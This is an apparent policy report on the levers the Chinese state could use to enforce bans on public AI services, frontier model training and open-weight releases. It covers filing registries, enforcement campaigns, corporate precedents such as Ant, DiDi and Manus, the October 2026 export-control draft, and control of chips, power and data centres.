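The CAC completed 238 filings in 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and 446 in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). It completed 497 in the first ten months of 2026. The review therefore does not seem to be much of a bottleneck for ordinary services, despite Apple's experience.

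Registrations have lately grown faster than filings. Local offices added 68 registrations in May and June (TMTPost, *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026), 133 in July and August (Yicai, *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026), and 224 in September and October. An earlier campaign against apps that had skipped the procedure probably accounts for part of the rise.

Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, the southern province that includes Shenzhen, account for roughly 60 percent of filed services nationally, though their counts are from different dates. Beijing had 325 by 28 October, according to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). Guangdong had 266 by 24 November, according to Yicai's *广东省新增36款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), and Shanghai had 171 in mid-July. An order to close public services would pass mainly through three local offices, which already know the companies concerned.

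The register is a much poorer guide for a ban on training. It lists services, so a large company can appear on it several times. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot were both on it by April 2025, China Daily reported, but so were hundreds of products whose makers almost certainly could not train a frontier model. A laboratory that trains a frontier model but offers nothing to the public does not have to appear on it.

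### Removing products that skipped the system

The CAC enforces filing mostly through campaigns. In April 2025 it began one against the misuse of AI, aimed at face-swapping, voice-cloning and unlabelled AI content. CGTN, the state broadcaster's international arm, reported in *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) that the authorities had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products by 21 June, including web apps, agents and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one such as WeChat).

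That number is probably less impressive than it sounds. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that the Shanghai office alone had taken down about 2,700 agents by 12 June, working through platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Bilibili. If the national total includes those agents, they make up about three quarters of it. Anyone can build a simple agent on such a platform, and removing one barely affects a company.

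The 2026 campaign was larger and aimed directly at filing. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reports that the CAC announced it on 30 April, planned it to last four months and included checks on whether large models had registered. Companies that had failed to file or register headed the first phase's list of targets. By 6 July the authorities had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts and removed nine open-source datasets, according to a CAC statement carried by Xinhua. The Beijing office combined self-inspection by platforms with patrols, automated screening and tips, and Huawei added a check for filing numbers to its app store. OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) puts the total by 1 September at 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps removed or penalised.

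These are the regulator's own figures, and "dealt with" can mean anything from an order to correct a label to permanent removal. At the end of June the register held 1,586 filed services and registered apps together, and in about ten weeks officials had found nearly nine times as many products that broke some rule. Many had broken rules unrelated to filing, but China clearly has far more AI products on offer than the register lists, and the CAC learns of the rest only by searching.

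Individuals can face serious consequences. The founder of Alien Chat, an AI companion service, faces criminal prosecution over pornographic content that the AI generated, according to Chambers. Large companies tend to act before they are forced to. Alibaba and ByteDance shut down human-like bots in July 2026, around the time the companion rules took effect, according to *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots*. This is encouraging evidence for a ban on public services, since the companies with the most users also have the most to lose by waiting.

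Agents will be the hardest AI services for the filing system to handle, because they are numerous, easy to build and able to act without a person approving each step. The joint guidelines of May 2026 cover agents' security, technical standards and adoption by industry. Tang's *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (2026) reports that the guidelines define agents as systems with autonomous perception and memory, among other abilities. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents the guidelines as part of the AI+ plan, and Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) links them to Beijing's aim of widespread AI integration by 2027.

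Like other joint notices, the guidelines create no penalties. Agents offered to the public are still subject to the ordinary filing and registration rules. Agents that run inside a company, where they might write code or operate its servers, do not need a filing number, although they are the kind that raises concerns about loss of control.

### The Article 2 exemption

Article 2 of the Interim Measures limits the filing system's reach by exempting organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The exemption applies at any scale, from a student's experiment to a training run on tens of thousands of chips.

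According to 朱 and 吕, a company that installs a question-answering system on a closed network for its own staff does not have to file, though it still has duties under the laws on data and personal information. In principle, the same reasoning exempts a developer from filing if it builds a frontier model and lets only its own engineers use it, for instance to speed up the design of the next one.

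The Measures cover some aspects of training. Article 7 requires providers to use data and base models from lawful sources. Article 19 lets inspectors question a provider about its training data and algorithm, and requires the provider to give technical help. Because most leading Chinese developers run public services, the CAC can inspect them under this article. But the questions concern the service under inspection, so a developer could answer them all truthfully without mentioning a larger model it was training.

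An August 2026 article in Compliance Week, a trade magazine, argued in favor of the system. It said that Washington had to issue a sudden directive to stop Anthropic's models that June, whereas China already controls release through a filing system that it has run since 2023 and could simply extend. This is a fair description of release, since the CAC can stop a dangerous model from reaching the Chinese public with less improvisation than the American government needed. But filing doesn't help the CAC notice the model before release, and the tests it relies on at release check for the wrong dangers.

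Extending the system to training would take more than deleting the exemption. The CAC would also need a workable definition of the models covered and tests for abilities that the 31 risks leave out. It could draw on its offices in every province and several years of experience with AI companies, though most of that experience is in judging what chatbots say.

The duty to file does not clearly apply to a developer that only posts an open-weight model for download. The Measures define a provider as someone who offers a service, including through a programming interface, so the duty falls on whoever then runs the model for the public. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. Some observers took Xi's July 2026 call to encourage open source as settling the matter, but Webster points out that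 Xi also asked in that speech for stronger risk awareness and for AI to stay secure and controllable.

### If the CAC suspended every filing tomorrow

If the CAC suspended every filing and registration tomorrow, it would have a weak legal basis, because Article 21 allows suspension only for serious or uncorrected violations, and most of the 1,245 filed services have committed none. It would have a clearer legal basis under rules from 2018, which let a CAC or police office at city level or above order a service, by written notice, to carry out a new security assessment. The CAC could send that notice to every service and ask companies to stay offline until it had accepted the results. Judging by how Alibaba and ByteDance behaved in July, the large companies would probably comply without arguing.

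The big chatbots would close within hours, because they run on company servers and each company can shut its own down without any action by users. Programming interfaces for mainland customers would close too, since the Measures explicitly cover them. That would take down most of the 955 registered applications without a separate order, because an application can register only if it calls a filed model. Businesses that had built customer service or office software on those interfaces would lose access the same day, and they would complain to ministries that have spent two years urging them to adopt AI.

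Within days, app stores would stop offering the apps. Huawei's store already checks filing numbers, and Apple is collecting the same information. Some developers would try to keep going by moving their app to an open-weight model on a rented server, which would be easy to do but illegal without a filing.

**Over weeks**, local offices would search for these and for the thousands of products that never registered. In the 2026 campaign they dealt with about 200 products a day. They could work faster if inspectors only had to check whether a product uses generative AI, without judging its content or labels. Small agents and mini-programs would keep reappearing, but they contribute little to the dangers that motivate a ban on superintelligence.

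AI that runs on the phone would be harder to switch off. Ten such services completed filing between July and October 2026. The national standard requires users to activate them through official channels and providers to push security updates whenever the phone is online. A provider could therefore refuse new activations at once and perhaps disable existing copies with an update, but a phone that stayed offline would keep its model.

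Closing a company's AI service to the public would not stop it from training models. The standard requires companies to keep their training environment separate from the one that serves users, to prevent leaks and improper access, so a company can shut down the second without touching the first. Training might even speed up for a while, because the developer could use the chips that had been answering users to train its next model. Answering users takes a lot of chips, and in November TechNode reported that DeepSeek had cited capacity constraints as users ran into chat limits.

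Internal use would also continue. Engineers could keep using unreleased models to write code and run experiments, and a bank or hospital with a model on its own servers could keep it for its staff. People could keep privately using weights they have already downloaded. A programmer in Chengdu who runs an open-weight model at home provides no service to anyone, so this doesn't break the Measures.

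Chinese AI services would also remain available abroad. The Measures cover services to the public in mainland China, so a company that serves only users abroad does not have to file. The proposed export controls would not close this gap because they leave out online access, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* explained. A developer cut off from its users at home could therefore keep selling overseas and spend the income on training.

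## The state's hold over the leading AI companies

The filing system gives the CAC control over AI products, but a ban on training would have to reach the people who decide what a company builds. That is a small group, because seven companies headquartered in four cities train most of China's strongest models.

| Company | City | Models | Owners and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | DeepSeek | Founder Liang Wenfeng, whose hedge fund High-Flyer paid for the early work; reportedly $15 billion from Tencent and the battery maker CATL in October 2026 |
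| Alibaba | Hangzhou | Qwen | Shareholders in New York and Hong Kong; in 2025 it promised 380 billion yuan for cloud computing and AI over three years |
| Moonshot AI | Beijing | Kimi | Founder Yang Zhilin; Alibaba bought about 36 percent in an early round, and Tencent also invested |
| Zhipu (Z.ai abroad) | Beijing | GLM | Grew out of Tsinghua University; several city governments' funds, Alibaba and Tencent; Hong Kong listing in January 2026 |
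| ByteDance | Beijing | Doubao | Private; founder Zhang Yiming, employees and mostly foreign funds |
| MiniMax | Shanghai | MiniMax | Founder Yan Junjie; Alibaba and Tencent among the early backers; Hong Kong listing in January 2026 |
| Tencent | Shenzhen | Hunyuan | Shareholders in Hong Kong, the largest of them the Dutch investment company Prosus |

The companies are also tied to one another. If the report of DeepSeek's $15 billion, repeated in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), is right, Tencent has invested in all four start-ups. Alibaba has invested in three. Both also rent out computing power, so pressure on these two old and very exposed companies would reach most of the young ones.

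With so few companies, officials could deliver an order in an afternoon. They already know the people who run them. In February 2025 Xi met private entrepreneurs in Beijing, including Liang, Tencent's Pony Ma and Alibaba's founder Jack Ma. Chief executives who received the order in person couldn't credibly claim later that it was unclear, whereas a provincial start-up might honestly misunderstand a notice it read online. The companies would also watch each other. They hire from the same small pool of researchers, so a lab that secretly kept training after six rivals had stopped would find it hard to hide this from its researchers' former colleagues.

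The count of seven is a judgement. Baidu, Huawei, Xiaomi, the start-up StepFun and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory also train large models, and a slightly lower cutoff would include a dozen or more developers. The cutoff matters most for a long ban. On the first day officials would need to stop the developers closest to the frontier, but after a year they would also need to stop any that had caught up with the old frontier.

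### What the companies want to build

The leaders of these companies talk openly about machines that surpass people, and several talk about AI that improves itself. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke most clearly at the company's cloud conference in September 2025, calling artificial general intelligence a certainty and only a starting point, with superintelligence as the goal. Wu described three stages of AI development, in the last of which AI learns directly from the physical world and improves on its own.

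MiniMax has gone furthest in describing AI self-improvement as already under way. When it released M2.7 in March 2026, it called it its first model to take a deep part in its own development, and said it could do 30 to 50 percent of the work of one of its research teams. These are the company's own claims, and running experiments for a research team is far from designing a successor unaided. Zhipu's founder Tang Jie named continual learning and self-evolution among the company's research priorities for 2026. Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent hired from OpenAI, said in January 2026 that self-improvement had already begun, though gradually, and pointed to coding tools that write most of their own code.

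Liang Wenfeng speaks in public less than the others. In a 2024 interview Liang said that DeepSeek's aim was artificial general intelligence, which might take two, five or ten years but would come within our lifetimes. Moonshot's Yang Zhilin addressed the danger more directly at a conference in Beijing in January 2026. Yang described asking the company's own chatbot whether people should go on developing AI that might threaten them. The chatbot said yes, because stopping would put a ceiling on human civilisation, and Yang presented this as a good answer.

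These founders might still obey a ban. Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024, which include a promise not to develop a model at all if its risks can't be kept below a set threshold. But unlike a fine or a new content rule, a ban on training would interfere with what these founders set out to do. Some of them would look for a way to carry on, perhaps by renaming the work or moving it abroad. How far they could do so depends on the means the party-state has to control them.

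### The levers

The state's mildest tool is to summon a company's executives to a meeting, known as a *yuetan* ("talk by appointment"). Regulators commonly use these meetings to give informal guidance. They need no finding of guilt to call one, and the guidance can take effect as soon as the executives return to the office. It carries weight because the regulator could take harsher measures next.

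An internet company in China needs a telecoms licence to run a commercial website, a filing number for its chatbot and further permits if it handles payments, news or video. Large companies with many products have a lot to lose if the state withdraws these. A laboratory that only does research holds few licences, so the threat is weakest against the kind of developer that the filing system also misses.

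Approval of share listings gives regulators a strong hold on companies that are about to raise money. Since March 2023, mainland companies that want to sell shares abroad, including in Hong Kong, have had to file with the China Securities Regulatory Commission, which can stop a listing that endangers national security. Zhipu and MiniMax both went through this process, and DeepSeek may be next, since its latest fundraising reportedly comes ahead of a listing. The regulator loses this veto once a company's shares trade, but foreign governments could then learn of an order to stop training more easily. Hong Kong law requires listed companies to disclose information that would move their share price, which such an order would certainly do. An order to MiniMax or Zhipu would therefore be much harder to keep quiet than one to a private company.

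The Communist Party's constitution calls for a Party branch wherever three or more members work, and China's Company Law obliges companies to let the branch operate. In a private company the branch has no formal vote on business decisions, and people often overstate its day-to-day role. In enforcing a ban, it would be more useful for gathering information than for directing the company, because some of the engineers who run the training jobs are Party members with a duty to report.

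The state holds shares in AI companies in two main ways. One is the "golden share", a stake of about 1 percent that comes with a board seat. A state-owned entity bought one in ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary in 2021, and an official from the internet regulator joined the board. State investors took similar stakes in Alibaba subsidiaries. The purpose was mostly to supervise content, but a director who sees the budget would also notice the cost of a large training run, and so could help Beijing enforce a ban. The other is ordinary investment by local governments. Zhipu raised money from funds linked to Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu within a few weeks in March 2025. Those cities want their money back, and a ban would destroy the investment, so they could lobby Beijing against it.

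The government can use investment review to stop foreign buyers. An office run by the NDRC and the commerce ministry has screened foreign investment for security risks under rules in force since January 2021. The office has 15 working days to decide whether to review a deal, 30 for an ordinary review and 60 for a special one, and it can order a completed deal reversed.

Under the Exit and Entry Administration Law, government departments can bar citizens from leaving China if they think the departure may harm national security or interests. They can do this without going to court or waiting for a criminal charge. This might be the state's most important power after the first week of a training ban, because a laboratory's knowledge is mostly in its staff, and thirty researchers who were free to leave could start again in Singapore.

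Criminal prosecution backs up the state's other means of control. Since no law makes training a model a crime, prosecutors would have to charge something else. China's Criminal Law allows up to three years in prison for internet providers that refuse official orders to correct security failures, but only if serious consequences follow, such as a mass leak of user data. Investigators who look hard enough at a large company's taxes, data handling or dealings with officials will often find something to charge. Founders of AI companies understand this risk from cases like that of Bao Fan, an investment banker who arranged many of China's biggest technology mergers. Bao vanished in February 2023, and his bank could say only that he was cooperating with an investigation. He was reportedly released in August 2025.

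### Ant Group and DiDi, day by day

Two cases from the crackdown on technology companies give actual times for these levers.

| | Ant Group | DiDi |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 24 October 2020: Jack Ma criticises financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai | 30 June 2021: shares start trading in New York |
| First official move | 2 November: four regulators summon Ma and two executives | 2 July: the CAC opens a security review and stops new registrations |
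| Main blow | 3 November: the exchanges halt the listing, two days before trading | 4 July: the CAC orders app stores to remove the app |
| Next step | April 2021: regulators order Ant to become a financial holding company | 16 July: seven agencies send inspectors into DiDi's offices |
| Fine | July 2023: 7.1 billion yuan, almost $1 billion | July 2022: 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion |

Ant's listing would have raised at least $34 billion, more than any before it, and investors had already placed their orders. Regulators stopped it one day after they summoned the executives and ten days after Ma's speech. They had DiDi's app removed from app stores four days after its shares began trading. Both companies obeyed at once and neither went to court. Ma, previously one of the world's most visible businesspeople, stayed out of public view for almost three months. When Ant bought back some of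 its shares in 2023, it valued itself at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of what investors had expected in 2020.

Regulators moved quickly against Ant and DiDi, but both companies kept serving their existing users. In each case the regulators acted on a third party that controlled something the company wanted, the stock exchanges for Ant and the app stores for DiDi. People kept paying with Ant's Alipay, and anyone who already had the DiDi app could still order a car. DiDi began signing up new users again in January 2023, after eighteen months. Regulators wanted to discipline these companies while keeping their services, and they chose measures that did both.

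A ban on training would require companies to stop their own engineers' work inside their own buildings, which neither Ant nor DiDi had to do. Officials could not block a training run through an exchange or app store, so they would have to rely on the companies' managers to carry out the order. An engineer can stop a run in minutes, and Ant's fate gives managers strong reason to comply. But officials would need inspectors, informers or readings from the data centre to know whether a company had obeyed, whereas anyone could see within hours whether Ant and DiDi had.

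DiDi's case also suggests that informal guidance may not be enough to enforce a ban. Officials at the CAC had reportedly urged the company to delay its listing, but DiDi went ahead, apparently because nobody had explicitly ordered it not to, even though Chinese companies supposedly follow such hints. If DiDi ignored the CAC's guidance when a $4.4 billion share sale was at stake, a founder who believes that superintelligence is a few years off might ignore similar guidance. Leaders who wanted a training ban to hold would have to state it plainly and in the name of someone senior.

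### Travel limits and the Manus sale

Since 2025 officials have used the same levers on AI companies, mostly to keep people and technology in the country. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of February 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that the travellers might reveal secrets, or that the Americans might detain one of them as a bargaining chip, as happened to a Huawei executive in Canada in 2018. Two weeks later the technology site The Information reported that some DeepSeek staff had been made to hand in their passports.

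These are press reports of private instructions. The government published no rule, and outsiders can't tell how many people the limits cover or how strictly they are applied. The reports show that officials had a working list of key people at DeepSeek within two months of the release of R1, the model that made the company famous. A ban would need such a list, though the limits were not designed as part of one.

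The sale of Manus was a harder test of the state's hold over AI companies. A company with Chinese founders launched Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer, in March 2025. Within months it had moved its headquarters to Singapore and laid off most of its staff in China. At the end of December 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced that it was buying the company, which was by then formally Singaporean, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

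Beijing did not accept that reading. On 8 January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. In March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had called two of the founders to a meeting in Beijing, then barred them from leaving the country. In late April the NDRC's review office blocked the sale and ordered the parties to unwind it. According to *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a commentary on the joint guidelines for agents issued about two weeks later, the decision signalled that Beijing now treats agents as strategically sensitive.

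The Manus process took about four months, compared with two weeks or less for Ant and DiDi, partly because Meta had announced the deal before Chinese officials acted. Regulators stopped Ant's listing before any money changed hands, but with Manus they had to unwind an existing deal. A government can order shares returned and accounts separated, but it can't undo what Meta's engineers had learned in the preceding months about how the product worked.

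Moving to Singapore did not put the founders out of reach, because they were Chinese citizens who came when the authorities called. For other founders who want to keep building under a training ban, one obvious conclusion is to leave earlier, take the whole family and not come back for meetings. Such threats work best on people who still have something to lose in China. All seven leading companies do, because their staff, data centres and customers are mostly there, but a small team with a few laptops and rented servers abroad has less to lose.

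### The export-control draft of October 2026

The Manus affair exposed a gap in the written rules, and the government moved to fill it six months later. The export catalogue dates from 2001. Exporters may not transfer technologies it bans, and they need a licence for those it restricts. Under the ordinary procedure, a licence can take 30 working days for a first review and another 15 once the contract is signed. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the ministries added the technology behind personalised recommendations to the catalogue. This gave Beijing a veto over the sale of TikTok's algorithm without naming TikTok in the rules.

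The draft of 16 October 2026 does something similar for AI models on a much larger scale. It covers 40 technologies, of which 14 would be banned from export and 26 restricted. The 23 AI items fall under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. According to 谢 and 黄, the ministry wants to ban exports of AI that writes and mutates malicious code, while AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities would need a licence.

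Whether a large model can be exported depends partly on its training data. ChinaTechNews, citing Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, reports a ban on exporting models trained on China's "core data", the legal category for data vital to national security and the economy. Models trained on "important data", the next category down, would need an export licence whatever their size. Agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work could not be exported. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that China also added voiceprint recognition and design technology for stacked AI chips and three-dimensional flash memory to its restricted list.

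The catalogue also covers any large model that was trained with more than 10^26 operations, has more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten by ability. DeepSeek said that it trained V3, its December 2024 model, in about 2.8 million chip-hours. Even at the chips' full rated speed, that comes to no more than 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The catalogue probably includes the ranking test to cover models like V3, which get strong results from relatively little computing.

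These numbers could matter more for a ban on training than for exports. The commerce and science ministries have now drafted the kind of checkable definition that a training ban has lacked, and a 2023 American executive order used the same 10^26 figure when it required developers to report large training runs. Two of the three tests would work well for a training ban, because a developer knows before a run starts how much computing it plans to use and how many parameters the model will have. The third test, whether a model ranks in the world's top ten, can't be applied until the model has been trained, which is too late for a ban on training.

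Companies had considerable influence on the draft. In July, Reuters reported that the authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The October text does not cover online access. Two lawyers from the Dacheng firm who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that the control points for some AI items had changed after the first draft, and that the published version reflects many of the companies' concerns. Companies had a similar influence on the Interim Measures in 2023.

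Officials in the July talks were discussing models that these companies had not released. So at least some parts of the government know that such models exist and can raise them with the developers, although no rule requires a company to report what it is training. This is the closest thing to evidence that Beijing knows what the laboratories are developing, but it falls well short of showing that Beijing knows about everything there.

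The permanent rule is still a draft, but a temporary one is already in force. The notice by 商务部 (2026), the commerce ministry, requires exporters to register transfers of any listed technology, including exports already under way, from the day of publication until the final catalogue takes effect. This covers selling ownership of a technology abroad and licensing it for use there. It also covers cases where the owner or actual controller of a technology in China becomes a foreign entity, which fairly describes what happened at Manus. Exporters must state who receives the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. They decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

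The ministries could do this overnight because the Foreign Trade Law already gave them the power. The Interim Measures took 126 days, though the comparison is a little unfair because registering is a much lighter duty. Still, it shows how quickly a regulator can bind the whole industry when a law is already in place, and export control is the only field of AI policy where China has such a law.

### Clearing DeepSeek and MiniMax

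On 22 October, six days after the notice, Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the procedure. Reports differ on what the companies had obtained. 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) says that they registered and then completed their open release and overseas licensing. English-language reports described this as state approval, as in AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026). A Thai report, posttoday's *จีนไฟเขียว "DeepSeek-MiniMax" ส่งออกโมเดล AI ลุยตลาดโลก* (2026), says that Beijing gave a green light.

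Registration and approval differ in substance, not just in translation. A company that must register has to inform the ministry, and the temporary rule doesn't require the ministry's approval. But Chinese filing rules have turned into approval requirements before, and a company that sees two rivals publicly praised for registering will probably wait for some sign of approval before it publishes its own weights. All of these reports rely on a single account, and neither company had replied to Reuters when the news came out.

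The account was plainly trying to reassure people. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes its assurance that AI companies "can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual". The next day, the account added that internet users abroad were urging other Chinese developers of open models to follow. Under the draft, several other kinds of export get the same automatic licence as open release, including building and running a company's own computing centre abroad, having chips made there and doing joint research with foreign resources. The ministry calls this, roughly, export on declaration. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization can expect further help.

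The ministries could end automatic licensing without changing the rest of the catalogue. They would only have to move open release of listed models from the automatic track to the ordinary one and then refuse the licences, or put those models in the banned column. Few companies would be affected, at least two of them have already registered, and a breach would leave evidence on a public website. A ban on releasing the weights of new frontier models is now probably the easiest of the three bans for China to impose quickly. If the order came from the top leadership, the ban could be in force within days.

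### What a ban on releasing weights would miss

An export rule stops technology from leaving China but doesn't stop its release within the country. A developer could give a model's weights to a thousand Chinese companies without exporting anything. Some would copy the weights to servers abroad, knowingly or not, and the ministry would have to investigate a thousand possible sources instead of one. A ban on release would need a second order, probably from the CAC or MIIT, that covered publication at home and required Chinese model-hosting sites to remove banned models.

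Online access would stay open as well. This is a much smaller worry than releasing the weights, because foreign users of a programming interface never hold them and the developer can cut those users off at any time. But a competitor can collect a model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them, a method known as distillation. The copy is usually weaker than the original, and the original developer can't control it. The draft also exempts lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. Though these versions are small, their weights would still be stored on phones in other countries.

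Chinese open models had already been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide by late August 2026, according to an industry ministry official in 人民邮电报's *我国人工智能开源大模型全球累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). A commerce ministry official repeated the figure on 18 September, according to 羊城派's *商务部：中国的人工智能大模型全球累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). The number of separate copies must be far smaller, because automated systems download the same model again each time they start up. Many of the models are also small or out of date. Even if only one download in ten thousand left a lasting copy, there would be a million copies around the world.

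China can't recall model weights that have already been released, and the draft exempts them as technology already in the public domain. DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that lets anyone use, change and resell it. The company could delete its own page and ask Hugging Face, the American site where most people find such models, to do the same, but copies on private machines would still work. People would also keep improving them, because training an existing model further costs far less than starting from nothing, and a group trying to get round a ban would begin with the best weights it could find.

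The exemption also means that each release permanently reduces what a later ban could cover, because a model published under an automatic licence enters the public domain and leaves the catalogue's reach. A ban imposed in December 2026 would hold back models finished after that date but would not affect those that DeepSeek and MiniMax had cleared in October. Each month that open release continues, the gap between the strongest model that can't be recalled and the strongest model in existence narrows slightly.

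## Control of chips, data centres and electricity

A company that trains a frontier model in private does not have to file anything with the CAC, and its managers could promise to stop training and then continue. The equipment is harder to hide, because a large training run needs thousands of chips working together for weeks, a building that can cool them and a large supply of electricity. Officials who control any of these could check whether a company had obeyed a ban, or stop the run without its cooperation.

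Training runs vary widely in how much equipment they need. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia chips in about two months, drawing roughly 3 megawatts, less than many factories use. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats this claim as open to question. A cluster of that size would draw about 90 megawatts.

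### Who controls the supply

Two companies owned by the central government, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, deliver nearly all of China's electricity. The main exception is western Inner Mongolia, where the regional government owns the grid company. Inner Mongolia has cheap power and a cold climate, and is attracting some of the largest AI sites. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre there that could eventually draw about a gigawatt.

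Grid companies can cut off large users quickly. In August 2022, when a drought left Sichuan province short of hydropower, the authorities gave industrial users in 19 cities about a day's notice to stop production. Most factories there stayed shut for more than a week. A province could do the same to a data centre, but this would be a crude way to stop a training run. Backup generators would keep the chips running until the fuel ran out, and the cut might also affect a bank or hospital with computers in the same building. Some wind and solar farms now supply users directly, without the public grid. Officials would probably achieve more by threatening to cut the power than by cutting it.

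The NDRC's "East Data, West Compute" programme steers companies to build data centres in inland regions with spare energy. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 633 large and very large data centres and 14 national supercomputing centres in 2023. NDRC rules require an energy review before construction starts on any project that will use 5 million kilowatt-hours a year or more. That is an average of about 570 kilowatts, enough for only a few hundred AI chips, so provincial officials should have a file on almost every purpose-built AI site. The review covers how much energy the site will use and how efficiently, but not which models will run there.

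China's data centres belong to both state-owned and private companies. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* describes Zhangjiakou, a city north-west of Beijing, where Alibaba, Tencent and other private operators have sites close to those that China Mobile and China Unicom were building. These two and China Telecom, the state's telecom operators, own most of the long-distance fibre and also rent out computing. China Telecom and Alibaba share a cluster of 10,000 Alibaba-designed chips, according to Blackridge Research's *Alibaba and China Telecom Launch Data Center with 10,000 Zhenwu AI Chips*.

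Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax rent much of their computing from cloud companies, the largest of which belong to Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei. A cloud company knows how many chips each customer has rented and for how long, and it can lock a customer out in minutes. An order to three or four cloud companies would therefore cut off the start-ups even if their founders refused to cooperate. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance own the computing they use, so officials would have to rely on the same managers who run the training.

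Chinese chip production is even more concentrated. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, one foundry, the partly state-owned SMIC, makes all of Huawei's high-volume chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 AI chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. An order to SMIC could end that supply, but the chips already delivered would keep working for years.

The last column of this table is an estimate.

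| Who controls it | What they supply | Who could tell them to stop | Effect on a run already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Grid, China Southern Power Grid | Electricity in most provinces | NDRC and its energy administration, provincial governments | Stops it within hours, or days if generators take over |
| Inner Mongolia's regional grid company | Electricity in the west of the region | Regional government | The same |
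| China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom | Buildings, rented chips, network links | MIIT, and the Party, which appoints their heads | Stops it within hours on rented chips |
| Cloud businesses of Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei | Rented chips | CAC or MIIT, through the companies' managers | Stops it within hours if the managers cooperate |
| NDRC and provincial planning offices | Approval of new sites | State Council | None |
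| SMIC | New Chinese chips | MIIT | None |

State banks could slow construction too. China Banking News' *Why China believes it will win the global AI race* summarises an argument by Cheng Shi, an economist at the investment arm of China's largest bank, that the state's power to direct credit and coordinate computing networks will be China's main advantage in AI. Beijing already uses informal guidance to get banks to lend to technology companies, and could presumably use it to stop them lending, though that would affect data centres in 2028 rather than AI models this winter.

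### What an inspector could see at Horinger

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, is one of the best-documented AI sites in China. Epoch AI, an American research institute, estimates the size of such sites from satellite images, company statements and visible cooling equipment. Its *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the computers there at 170 megawatts in three working buildings, with a fourth due to open in late December.

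A further building, due in early 2028, allows the clearest calculation. It reportedly has room for 100,000 chips, and about 76 percent of the racks in the area are in use, which gives 76,000 chips. Epoch AI expects the building to take the site from 216 to 351 megawatts:

- 351 − 216 = 135 megawatts for the new building
- 135 megawatts ÷ 76,000 chips ≈ 1.8 kilowatts per chip

The 1.8 kilowatts per chip include its share of the server and network equipment but not the cooling. An electric kettle uses about as much, but the chip runs day and night. Over a year the building would use about 1.2 billion kilowatt-hours, more than 200 times the threshold for an energy review. Nobody could build it without the grid company and the regional government knowing.

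A foreign government could also use satellite images to find a large data centre and look for signs that it is running. Epoch AI dated the opening of Horinger's first building to June 2025 because blurred colours in an image from that month showed that the fans on the cooling towers were turning. Later images showed water vapour above the towers, and cars parked in front of another building that had just started operating. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) reports that snow had settled in some of the fan openings at an Alibaba site in Zhangbei, Hebei province, which suggested that those units were switched off. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes using such images as one of several ways to check compliance with future AI agreements.

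Power is a poor measure of computing capacity, however. Zhangbei and Horinger draw 169 and 170 megawatts, but Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and Zhangbei only 32,000. Zhangbei has less because Alibaba uses the H20 there, a chip Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules. A ban that set its limit in megawatts would treat the two sites alike, so inspectors would need to go inside and count the chips by type.

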